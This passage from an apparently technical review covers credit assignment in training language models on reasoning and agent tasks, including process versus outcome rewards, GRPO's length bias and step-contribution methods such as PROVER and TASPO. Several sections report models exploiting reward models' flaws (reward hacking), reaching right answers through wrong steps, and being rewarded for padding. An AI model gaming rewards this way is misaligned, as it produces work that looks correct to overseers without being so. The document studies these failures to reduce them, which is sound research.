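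In the two-tool example, the first version would give A a label of about 0.9 and B about 0.6, which ranks them correctly. The second would label B positive 99.9% of the time. It would also give a positive label 57% of the time to a step that left only a 10% chance of success.

Both versions measure the chance of success after a step, not how much the step improved it. If a useful step raises that chance to 75%, an idle step taken next gets the same label. Methods that estimate each step's causal effect address this by comparing the chances with and without the step. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) point out another problem with continuations: a model may still reach the right answer after a wrong step.

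### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) ran the first comprehensive comparison of training on steps with training on results for a language task, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used grade-school maths problems and a 70-billion-parameter model. Their most outcome-based method generated 96 solutions to each problem, trained the model on those with the right final answer, and repeated the cycle. Their most process-based method trained the model to imitate human-written solutions.

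The researchers measured reasoning errors separately from wrong answers. For each model, human raters looked for wrong steps in the solutions to 200 problems that the model had answered correctly.

| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
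| Results only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two models got about the same number of answers wrong. But about one in five of the right answers from the model trained on results contained a wrong step, compared with one in nine for the model trained by imitation. In one example, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice on each outing, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly answered 12, but in its working it wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". A reward based on the final answer gives this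 solution full credit.

The raters often disagreed about which steps were wrong. If an error counts only when both raters flagged it, the two rates fall to 7.9% and 4.8%. If one rater is enough, they rise to 31.7% and 18.0%. The model trained on results does worse either way. However, the model trained on steps also learned from human-written solutions, so the type of feedback may not explain the whole gap.

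The reward models provide a closer comparison. Uesato and colleagues trained the process reward model on 1,560 solutions in which annotators had marked the first major mistake. It was only slightly better at choosing solutions than a reward model trained on final answers alone, and reinforcement learning with either one gave almost the same error rates. The process reward model started as a copy of the other, which may have made them more alike.

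The outcome reward model's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time but with the outcome labels only 77% of the time, even though it was trained on the outcome labels. The researchers suspect that recognising a wrong step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They caution that maths may be unusual, because a wrong step there rarely leads to the right answer. By contrast, an agent that skips a check often still succeeds at its task.

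### More labels and harder problems

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with GPT-4, a harder set of maths problems and far more feedback. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. The current reward model had rated most of these solutions highly even though their final answers were wrong, so the researchers knew it had misjudged at least one step in each of those.

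The process reward model reached the 78.2% mentioned above by choosing one of 1,860 attempts at each problem. An outcome reward model, which is trained on final answers, did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the process reward model's lead over both grew with the number of attempts. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 attempts each, the process reward model's choice was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

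These two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the difference in their performance may not come only from the type of feedback. The researchers therefore used the large process reward model to label solutions for smaller reward models, which were all trained on the same solutions and differed only in the feedback. Training on step labels worked better than training on outcome labels at every dataset size. Among the outcome labels, those the large model gave to whole solutions worked better than those based on checking the final answer, because a final-answer check counts a right answer as a success even when the reasoning is wrong.

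Step feedback probably has the advantage because it locates errors. The labels stopped at the first mistake, so both kinds of feedback give the same information about a correct solution. For a wrong solution, both show that there is an error, but only step feedback shows where the first one is.

Lightman and colleagues used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions, and deliberately did not train the solver on their scores. Their results therefore show that step labels make reward models better at choosing solutions, but don't show whether rewarding steps would train a better solver. The labellers also knew each problem's correct final answer, which helped them resolve their own misunderstandings. Knowing how a solution ended could have made its steps look better or worse, just as knowing the outcome changed how people judged surgeons' decisions in Baron and Hershey's study,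 but the researchers didn't test for this. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* said it was unknown how far the findings would extend beyond maths.

### Why reasoning models returned to final results

DeepSeek trained on results instead of steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with GRPO and 16 attempts per question. The model was rewarded only for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Software compared maths answers with known solutions and ran code against test cases. The model's accuracy on a 2024 maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

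The developers avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored results or steps, because over long training runs a model learns to exploit the reward model's flaws (reward hacking), and retraining the reward model takes a lot of resources. They had tried process reward models early on. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that they gave up partly because it is hard to divide general reasoning into steps and to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. They also suspected that human ideas of good reasoning would keep the model from finding better ways to reason.

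For requests with no checkable answer, DeepSeek did use reward models when training the full DeepSeek-R1, but with precautions:

- The model that scored helpfulness read only the final summary, so laborious-looking reasoning could not impress it directly.
- The preferred and rejected answers in its training data had similar lengths.
- Preference rewards applied only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

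Basing the reward on a checkable result keeps a rater's taste for effort out of it. This doesn't protect against faulty tests, and it would give the full reward to all the disorderly coding runs that Sahoo and colleagues call Lucky Passes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Adding a reward for keeping to one language made it more readable but slightly lowered performance.

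Later work has tried to restore feedback on steps without depending on a learned judge. *VeriGate* (2026), a method for adding step-level supervision to GRPO, warns against using process reward models as the main reward because a model in training can exploit the reward model's errors. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the judge with a program that checks whether each step of a solution takes and returns the types of data declared for it. This needs no step labels, and persuasive wording can't affect the result. But such checks may not catch padding, because a needless database search can still return the right type of data.

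Step feedback is even harder to give for agents. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that a single action often isn't clearly right or wrong, so developers have to estimate its correctness from how runs turn out. Step labels for agents can therefore reflect the same luck as outcome rewards, and developers need repeated runs from each step to average it out.

### GRPO is easier on long failures

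DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, which its developers interpreted as the model learning to think for longer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found another possible cause in the arithmetic of GRPO. The original version divides each attempt's total update by its number of tokens:

push on each token = credit / length of the attempt

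In the four-run example, a failed attempt has a credit of −1.73. If it is 100 tokens long, each token gets −0.0173. If it is 400 tokens long, each gets only −0.0043, so training discourages the long failure a quarter as strongly per token. Training also reinforces a short correct attempt more strongly per token than a long one. GRPO therefore favours short correct answers and long incorrect ones, even when the reward depends only on correctness.

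Liu and colleagues removed the division by length and called the new version Dr. GRPO. They trained a small Qwen model on maths problems with both methods. Answers got longer at first under both, but with standard GRPO they kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made incorrect answers substantially shorter. They also checked five open-source implementations of PPO, an older training method, and found the same flaw in all of them, although PPO's formula doesn't call for the division.

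It is unclear how much of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's growth this explains. The formula in *DeepSeekMath* divides by length, but the version in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each answer as a whole and doesn't show that division. Longer reasoning may also have been useful, though Liu and colleagues found that the model's answers with more self-reflection, such as rechecking a step, were not necessarily more accurate. The flaw also doesn't invalidate every finding that relies on standard GRPO. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only correct answers with training on only incorrect ones, and reported the same performance trends after removing the length bias.

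Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, which matters for lucky successes. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, the standard deviation is 0.24 and the success gets a credit of +3.9. If half the attempts succeed, the standard deviation is 0.5 and each success gets +1. A rare success on a hard problem deserves more credit, but dividing by the standard deviation roughly doubles the first group's weight relative to the second, even if the success was a fluke.

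### Process reward models favour wordy steps

Zheng and colleagues applied the padding test to process reward models. They lengthened the steps of maths solutions by repeating them or by telling a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to rewrite them in more words and keep any mistakes. When they checked 300 of the rewritten passages by hand, 95.3% had kept their meaning. The reward model consistently gave the longer versions higher scores.

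Their correction has three parts, and the final score of a step is

corrected score = s × (r − c) − α × length

Here r is the process reward model's original score, and c and α are constants. The number s, between 0 and 1, comes from a second, much smaller model that the researchers trained to track length. They added random noise to its input so that it would pick up wordiness rather than meaning. In the full version, they trained the two models together and penalised the process reward model whenever its scores correlated with length.

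For the main test, the reward model chose among 16 solutions to each problem, eight originals and a padded copy of each. These are the averages over two sets of maths problems, with solutions by Llama 3 70B:

| Correction | Correct solution chosen | Average length of chosen solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9% | 440 |
| Length penalty only | 58.2% | 398 |
| Penalty and second model, original reward model unchanged | 60.1% | 315 |
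| Full version, trained together | 61.5% | 258 |

The drop in length partly reflects the design of the test, since a reward model that stops favouring padding will more often choose an original solution over its padded copy. But an original and its copy have the same final answer, so the gain in accuracy must come from choices between different solutions. This suggests that wordiness had led the model to choose some wrong answers.

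The full correction raised accuracy by only about one point on solutions from two weaker models. A partial version slightly lowered the accuracy of another reward model, EurusPRM, on one of those sets of solutions. The fitted-curve correction for single answers transferred badly, cutting accuracy on the harder problems from 44.8% to 39.0%. When Zheng and colleagues used a corrected reward model to train a small solver with GRPO, the solver became more accurate and gave shorter answers.

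Extra steps are a separate problem from longer steps, and their effect depends on how developers combine the step scores. Suppose a solution has five steps that each score 0.95, and the model adds five idle steps that also score 0.95. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores, so the solution's score falls from 0.77 to 0.60. Zheng and colleagues use the lowest step score, which stays at 0.95.

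The process version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* rewards the padding. It measures each step's score in standard deviations from the group average, then gives every token the sum of these values from its own step to the end. If each step scores half a standard deviation above average, adding the idle steps raises the first step's credit from 2.5 to 5. Dividing by length doesn't cancel the gain, because the average credit per token also rises, from 1.5 to 2.75 if all steps are equally long. The same process reward model can therefore discourage extra steps when it is used to select solutions and encourage them when it is used to train a solver.

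### Can results teach a judge to find errors?

Uesato and colleagues' outcome reward model learned something about steps without step labels. In September 2026, Fan and colleagues turned this into a training method. Their judge reads a solution, reasons about it, labels each step as valid or not, and predicts whether the final result is correct. The reward depends only on the prediction about the final result. GRPO gives the same credit to everything the judge wrote, so if checking the steps helps it predict the result, training also reinforces the checking.

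In maths this worked well. On ProcessBench, where a judge must find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 after training on only 3,200 solutions. It then scored higher than GPT-5.4-Instruct (79.4) and Claude-4.7-Opus (79.3), which were not trained specifically for the task, but lower than OpenAI's o1-mini (87.9). A process reward model trained on the human labels in PRM800K scored 56.5, but it used a different base model.

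The gains on agent runs were much smaller. The same Qwen model's accuracy at finding the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1%, and two other models gained 2.5 and 4.5 points. Fan and colleagues attribute this to a looser link between steps and results. When an agent fails because it never took a necessary action, gathered too little evidence or explored unproductively, there may be no clearly wrong step to find.

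They also derive a lower limit on how much the judge's reasoning must reveal about the steps:

information about steps ≥ difficulty of predicting the result − judge's remaining error − uncertainty about the result once the steps are known

The last term is small in maths, where knowing which steps are valid leaves little doubt about whether the answer is right, but it is large when chance determines the result.

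A judge can also improve at predicting results without getting better at finding errors. One older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, quickly became more accurate in its predictions, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then declined. It had apparently learned a shortcut for telling that a solution was wrong. Judges that had to give their labels without reasoning first hardly improved at finding errors.

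The two-tool example shows why luck is a particular problem for this method. Suppose a judge sees which tool the agent picked, but not how the run ended, and has to predict success or failure. Its best prediction is success for either tool, since A works 90% of the time and B works 60% of the time. It will be right 75% of the time whether or not it considers the choice of tool, so the reward does not train it to recognize that B is worse. Rewarding accurate probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions would, because forecasts of 90% for A and 60% for B are more accurate than 75% for both.

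## Can credit be given to the steps that caused the result?

Developers can measure how much a step contributed if they can return the agent to that point and let it continue many times. Doing this for every step would take too many runs, so most training methods measure only a few steps or use a model's judgment instead. Human judgment is not a dependable substitute either. In a large collection of long failed runs, two annotators usually named different steps as the root cause.

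Correctness labels don't measure contribution, because a correct step can be padding and a mistaken step can help. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of completing a booking and sends the date in the wrong format. The server always responds to this error by listing the accepted formats, which raises the agent's chance to 60%, so the mistaken call contributed +0.20.

GRPO credits all of a run's steps equally, so it rewards many useless steps in successful runs and penalises many useful ones in failed runs. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) labelled the steps of thousands of coding runs and classed about 22% of the steps in successful runs as ineffective, compared with 40% in failed ones. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined a small model early in training, when 96.5% of its runs failed. Human annotators and an LLM judge found some sign of usefulness in 72.2% of the actions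 in those failed runs, although an action could qualify just by being valid.

### Rerunning the agent from a chosen step

A step's contribution is the change it makes to the probability of success. The direct way to measure it is to rerun the agent from that point. Developers save the environment and the agent's history just before the step. They let the agent continue from there many times, choosing its own next step each time, and count the successes. Then they repeat the process from the same saved state, but make the agent take the step in question first each time. The difference between the two success rates estimates the step's contribution.

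Left to choose, the agent may take the same step anyway, so a test for padding has to block it.

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur et al., 2024) applies this idea to language models. It proposes rewarding each reasoning step for its progress, meaning how much the step changes the chance of eventually reaching a correct answer. Unlike Math-Shepherd's labels, this reward is zero for an idle step that follows a useful one. The measured progress depends on which model completes the solution after each step, because a model that succeeds from every step or from none shows no progress at any of them.

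### How many continuations are enough?

Each continuation only succeeds or fails, so estimates from a few of them are very noisy. If the agent succeeds with probability p from the point before the step and q from the point after it, and developers run K continuations from each, then

variance of the estimated difference = [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / K

Suppose a step raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%. The top of the fraction is 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49. With 8 continuations from each point, the standard deviation of the estimate is 25 percentage points, far larger than the 10-point difference. With 100 it is still 7 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, developers need

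K = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.49 / 0.10² ≈ 385

continuations from each point, or 770 for one step. Measuring all the steps of a 40-step run this way would take more than 15,000 continuations, even if each point served as both the end of one step and the start of the next. Larger effects are cheaper to detect. A rise from 50% to 70% needs about 90 continuations from each point.

Training can use much noisier estimates than this because errors in both directions tend to cancel over thousands of updates. A developer who wants to know whether one particular step helped can't rely on errors canceling.

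### Using a judge to decide where to measure

Jung, Neelgund Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, cut the cost by measuring only one short segment per group of runs. Their method, PROVER, adds three stages to GRPO:

1. The agent attempts a task eight times. If one, two or three attempts succeed, an LLM judge reads the shortest successful run and can search the failed ones. It looks for a difficulty that recurs in the failures and selects the shortest segment of the successful run, at most four turns, that solves or avoids it.
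2. Software restores the environment to the points just before and just after the segment. The agent continues eight times from each.
3. If the success rate is higher after the segment, the software adds the difference to the credit of every token the agent wrote there.

For example, if two of the eight attempts succeed, each successful run gets a credit of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 (this version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation). If the agent succeeds in two of eight continuations from before the segment and five of eight from after it, the segment gets 0.75 + (0.625 − 0.25) = +1.125. The rest of the run keeps +0.75.

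Jung and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on household tasks in a text simulator, shopping on a simulated website, and questions that require searching Wikipedia. The table shows average success across the three:

| Training method | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with as many extra runs as PROVER uses | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| Continuations at fixed points in each successful run | 50.5% | 60.6% |
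| Judge labels actions directly, no continuations | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| PROVER with a random segment | not tested | 59.7% |
| PROVER | 59.4% | 64.4% |

The extra runs alone did not help, and neither did measuring a random segment, so much of PROVER's advantage comes from the judge's choice. It is less clear how much the measurement adds. PROVER did better than a method in which the same judge model labelled actions directly, but that method also labelled all eight runs and combined the labels differently. A cleaner test would give the judge's chosen segment a fixed bonus without running continuations. The scores come from repeated evaluations of the trained models, so they don't show how much results would vary if training were repeated.

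### When noise and luck look like contribution

PROVER counts negative estimates as zero, so its errors don't cancel out. Suppose a segment contributes nothing, and the chance of success is 50% both before and after it. With eight continuations from each point, the estimate is positive about 40% of the time, and the segment gets an average bonus of 0.10. A segment that raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points gets 0.16 on average. The useful segment still gets a larger bonus, but the difference is 0.06 instead of 0.10.

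The judges seem to find segments that matter. On the search questions, 58.5% to 72.4% of the segments they chose had positive estimates, depending on the judge model, compared with 19.5% of random segments. With eight continuations, chance alone would give positive estimates to at most 40% of idle segments, which is below the rate for every judge.

A more basic problem is that the difference across a segment includes the environment's response as well as the agent's choice. If the agent in the two-tool example picks B and B happens to work, nearly all continuations from after the tool's response would succeed. The estimate would be about +0.25, although picking B contributed −0.15. To remove this luck, developers have to repeat the tool call in each continuation instead of reusing the original response.

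Jung and colleagues assume that the same actions always get the same response. That is reasonable for a text simulator or a fixed copy of Wikipedia, but not for a live website or an unreliable server. There, the method could reward lucky choices, especially since it takes its segments only from successful runs.

The judge's instructions also limit which steps can get PROVER's bonus. The judge must not choose a failed action just because recovering from the error later helped, so the mistaken booking call would get no bonus. It also must not choose further searching when the agent already had what it needed. This second rule guards against giving padding the bonus, but idle steps outside the chosen segment still keep the successful run's positive credit.

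### Letting the judge divide the credit

Trusting the judge's opinion without running any continuations takes less compute. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Wang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that answer questions by searching in rounds. In its method, CW-GRPO, a judge reads each successful run and decides, for every round, whether the search found relevant evidence that earlier rounds had not and whether the agent interpreted the evidence correctly. A round counts as contributing only if both answers are yes.

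The run's credit is then split according to these answers:

credit for a round = run's credit × round's share × number of search rounds

In the version that worked best, the contributing rounds share the credit equally and the others get nothing. If a successful run has a credit of +1 and two of its four search rounds contributed, each of those two gets 1 × ½ × 4 = +2. The final answer keeps +1. In failed runs every round gets the same credit, because a sensible search can fail when the collection doesn't contain the fact.

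On 400 hard questions, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 31.4% correctly after training with CW-GRPO and 29.9% after GRPO, a difference equivalent to six questions. A smaller model improved from 21.0% to 22.3%. The larger model's accuracy fell to 29.2% when the researchers left the question about new evidence out of the judgment of steps, and to 28.6% when they left out the question about reasoning. Both are below plain GRPO, so weighting steps by an incomplete judgment may be worse than not weighting them at all, although differences this small could be partly chance.

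The judge agreed with human annotators 95% of the time on a sample of 97 rounds. This shows that it applied the criteria much as people did, but it doesn't show that the rounds it chose raised the chance of success. For example, a search can find new, relevant evidence that the agent would have found in the next round anyway.

Asking for new evidence discourages an agent from repeating a search. The judge's answers removed all credit from about 14% of the rounds in successful runs. However, a round can contain several searches. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the model made one search before training and two parallel searches afterwards. The second search helped it find the right date, but an agent could also learn to add searches because a round with more of them is more likely to find new evidence.

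### Finding the first mistake is a different task

Some methods described as credit assignment are designed to find errors. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) train a process reward model for maths using only whether each final answer was right. Their method, which they call learnable credit assignment, treats a solution as failing if any step fails.

At each step t, the reward model outputs a probability pₜ that the solution already contains an error. The software combines these into one prediction that the final answer is wrong:

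prediction = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …, with each weight wₜ proportional to exp(pₜ / α)

The weights add up to 1, and a smaller α puts more weight on the most suspicious step. Suppose three steps have probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Their plain average is 0.37, but the prediction is 0.52 with α = 1 and 0.87 with α = 0.2. If the answer is wrong, training raises all three probabilities, the third most strongly. Over many solutions, the model learns which steps distinguish wrong solutions from right ones.

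The obvious alternative of using only the highest probability failed because the model learned to score the complete solution at the last step and gave nearly the same meaningless value at every earlier step.

On ProcessBench, the method scored 40.2 out of 100 with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 38.1 for the next best method trained on the same data. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it scored 37.6, compared with 30.9 for the next best. Both of the method's scores are far below the 85.2 that Fan and colleagues' judge reached.

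Jia and colleagues object to labels based on continuations because a step's score then depends on what happens after it rather than on whether the step is correct. This is a good objection if the aim is to locate errors, but a step's contribution does depend on what happens after it. In a correct solution, the decisive insight and an idle restatement of the problem should both have an error probability near zero, so error probabilities don't distinguish the two.

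The method also assumes that a solution with the right answer contains no errors. This is sometimes false, as in the solution that counted a man's outings as face masks. In its basic form, the method treats everything after the first error as wrong, so it cannot represent a mistake that leads to a discovery.

### Keeping the verified result as the basis

A flawed estimate of contribution does less damage if it can only adjust the credit from a verified result. In TASPO, a method from Yang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*, each action gets

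credit = run's GRPO credit × weight, with the weight between 1 − ε and 1 + ε

where ε is less than 1 and the weights average 1 over the run. Suppose ε is 0.5. In a successful run with a credit of +1, a well-supported action might get +1.3 and a poorly supported one +0.7. In a failed run with a credit of −1, they might get −0.7 and −1.3. No action in a failed run can earn positive credit, however impressive it looks.

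The weights come from the agent's own model, and calculating them requires no new runs. Another language model reads successful attempts at the same task and writes advice for the run in question. The software then calculates how likely the agent's model was to take each action, with and without the advice in its prompt. Actions that the advice makes more likely get better credit.

Across three benchmarks and three small Qwen models, TASPO scored 10.6 percentage points higher than GRPO on average. In the most relevant comparison, on the household tasks, the success rate was 28.1% when the model was trained only to match its own advised behaviour, 75.0% with GRPO, 81.7% when the two training signals were added together, and 87.9% with TASPO. The advice was therefore a poor goal in itself but useful for dividing credit that came from verified results.

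Because the sign of the result is kept, every step of a lucky success also gets positive credit, whether or not it helped. With ε at 0.5, a padding step in that run gets at least half of the average credit. Training would therefore continue to reinforce padding that appears mainly in successful runs.

### Measurement or opinion?

Of these four methods, only PROVER measures what happened when the agent continued from different points.

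| Method | What determines a step's credit | Reruns the agent? | How an idle step could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROVER | Result, plus the measured change in success across one segment | Yes | Noise, luck in the environment's response, or the run's overall success |
| CW-GRPO | Result, divided according to a judge's answers | No | The judge wrongly counts it as contributing |
| Learnable credit assignment | Estimated probability of an error so far | No | It is correct, so it scores as well as a useful step |
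| TASPO | Result, adjusted by how far advice favours the action | No | The advice favours it, or the run succeeds |

Even PROVER relies on a judge to choose which segments to test. A judge that favours busy-looking segments would waste continuations on them, and because PROVER ignores negative estimates, some would get a bonus by chance. But a segment that makes success clearly less likely will rarely get one, even if the judge favours it. CW-GRPO has no such check, so if its judge shares the effort bias reported for Plan-RewardBench, that bias directly affects the agent's credit.

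TASPO's advice could introduce the same bias less directly. If successful agents habitually check everything twice, the advice may recommend double-checking whether or not it helped. Matching the advice to the particular run raised success on the household tasks to 86.3%, compared with 79.2% when the guidance came from a random successful run. Matching makes irrelevant advice less likely, but the improvement doesn't show that the recommended actions caused the successes.

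A reward can also limit padding without measuring contribution. *TRCA* gives part of its reward only to actions that meet a useful condition for the first time in a run, such as revealing a relevant fact. The list of conditions is fixed before training, so this part is capped however long the run gets. Another part can reward the same condition again, which leaves some incentive to repeat.

None of the experiments described here inserted idle steps to see how much credit they received. Such a test would be easy to add, since it needs only the padding test for judges and a record of each step's credit.

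### How well do people identify the decisive step?

If people could reliably name the step that decided a run, developers could use their answers to check these methods. The best evidence concerns failures. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 graduate students in computer science read failed runs that averaged 156 steps and looked for the earliest step that introduced a decisive error that the agents never repaired. A step that merely carried out an earlier bad instruction didn't count.

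Two annotators of the same run blamed the same step in only 40.3% of 310 pairs. Their choices were within five steps of each other in 50.3% of pairs and more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. Many of these runs involved several agents with different roles, such as a planner and a hotel specialist. Annotators who blamed the same role chose the same step 59.0% of the time, while those who blamed different roles typically chose steps 42 apart. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what went wrong rather than exactly where to mark it.

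The best automatic method tested did worse, matching a randomly chosen annotator 23.5% of the time on runs with more than one annotator.

The annotators of *CodeTracer* agreed much more often. Li and colleagues had two people independently annotate 15% of their runs and report a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 for the critical step. Kappa is not a percentage of matches. It corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

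When there are many steps to choose from, two people rarely pick the same one by chance, so correcting for chance agreement makes little difference. If chance agreement in LongRCA Bench were 2%, its 40.3% agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.39. The gap between the two studies is therefore probably real.

CodeTracer's procedure leaves less to judgment. Annotators start from the failing test and find the step that produced the error. They then identify the earlier decision that led to that step, and repeat until they find no earlier error. In LongRCA Bench, annotators used a shared definition and rules for difficult cases but searched the whole history for the root cause. Practice may have helped them agree, since only 24.7% of pairs had named the same step in a trial round on 100 runs with the same definition.

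The task was also easier in CodeTracer, so the procedure can't take all the credit:

- Its runs averaged 20 to 44 steps, depending on the software that ran the agent.
- Annotators had a reference solution and could enter the environment to check what had happened.
- Each annotator saw every model's attempts at the same task, which made recurring mistakes easier to recognise.
- The annotators were the paper's own authors, who knew the definitions well.
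- A failing test gives a clear place to start. Most of the runs in LongRCA Bench were travel plans, which can go wrong in several ways at once.

The 15% sample may also have included successful runs, which have no critical error for annotators to disagree about. Having the same people annotate the same runs with and without backward tracing would show how much the procedure helps.

Agreement would not prove that the chosen step caused the failure. Li and colleagues gave agents software-generated diagnoses of their failed runs and let them try again with the same budget. More of the runs then succeeded, but some failed runs would succeed on a second attempt anyway, and a hint can help without identifying the cause.

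An example from LongRCA Bench shows the difference between a plausible root cause and a tested one. An agent planning a trip with a $1,200 budget read nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights. It recorded five properties this way, in steps 73 to 77, and chose the one from step 74. The flights cost $596 and the room actually cost $634, so the plan was over budget even without food. The reference answer is step 73, where the misreading first appears. Zhang and colleagues note that the log doesn't show that step 74 depended on step 73, and that the automatic evaluator had failed the plan on other grounds without checking the budget. A direct test would restore the run to step 73, correct only that price, and let the agent continue from there many times. The correction would probably change nothing, because step 73 concerns a property the agent didn't choose.
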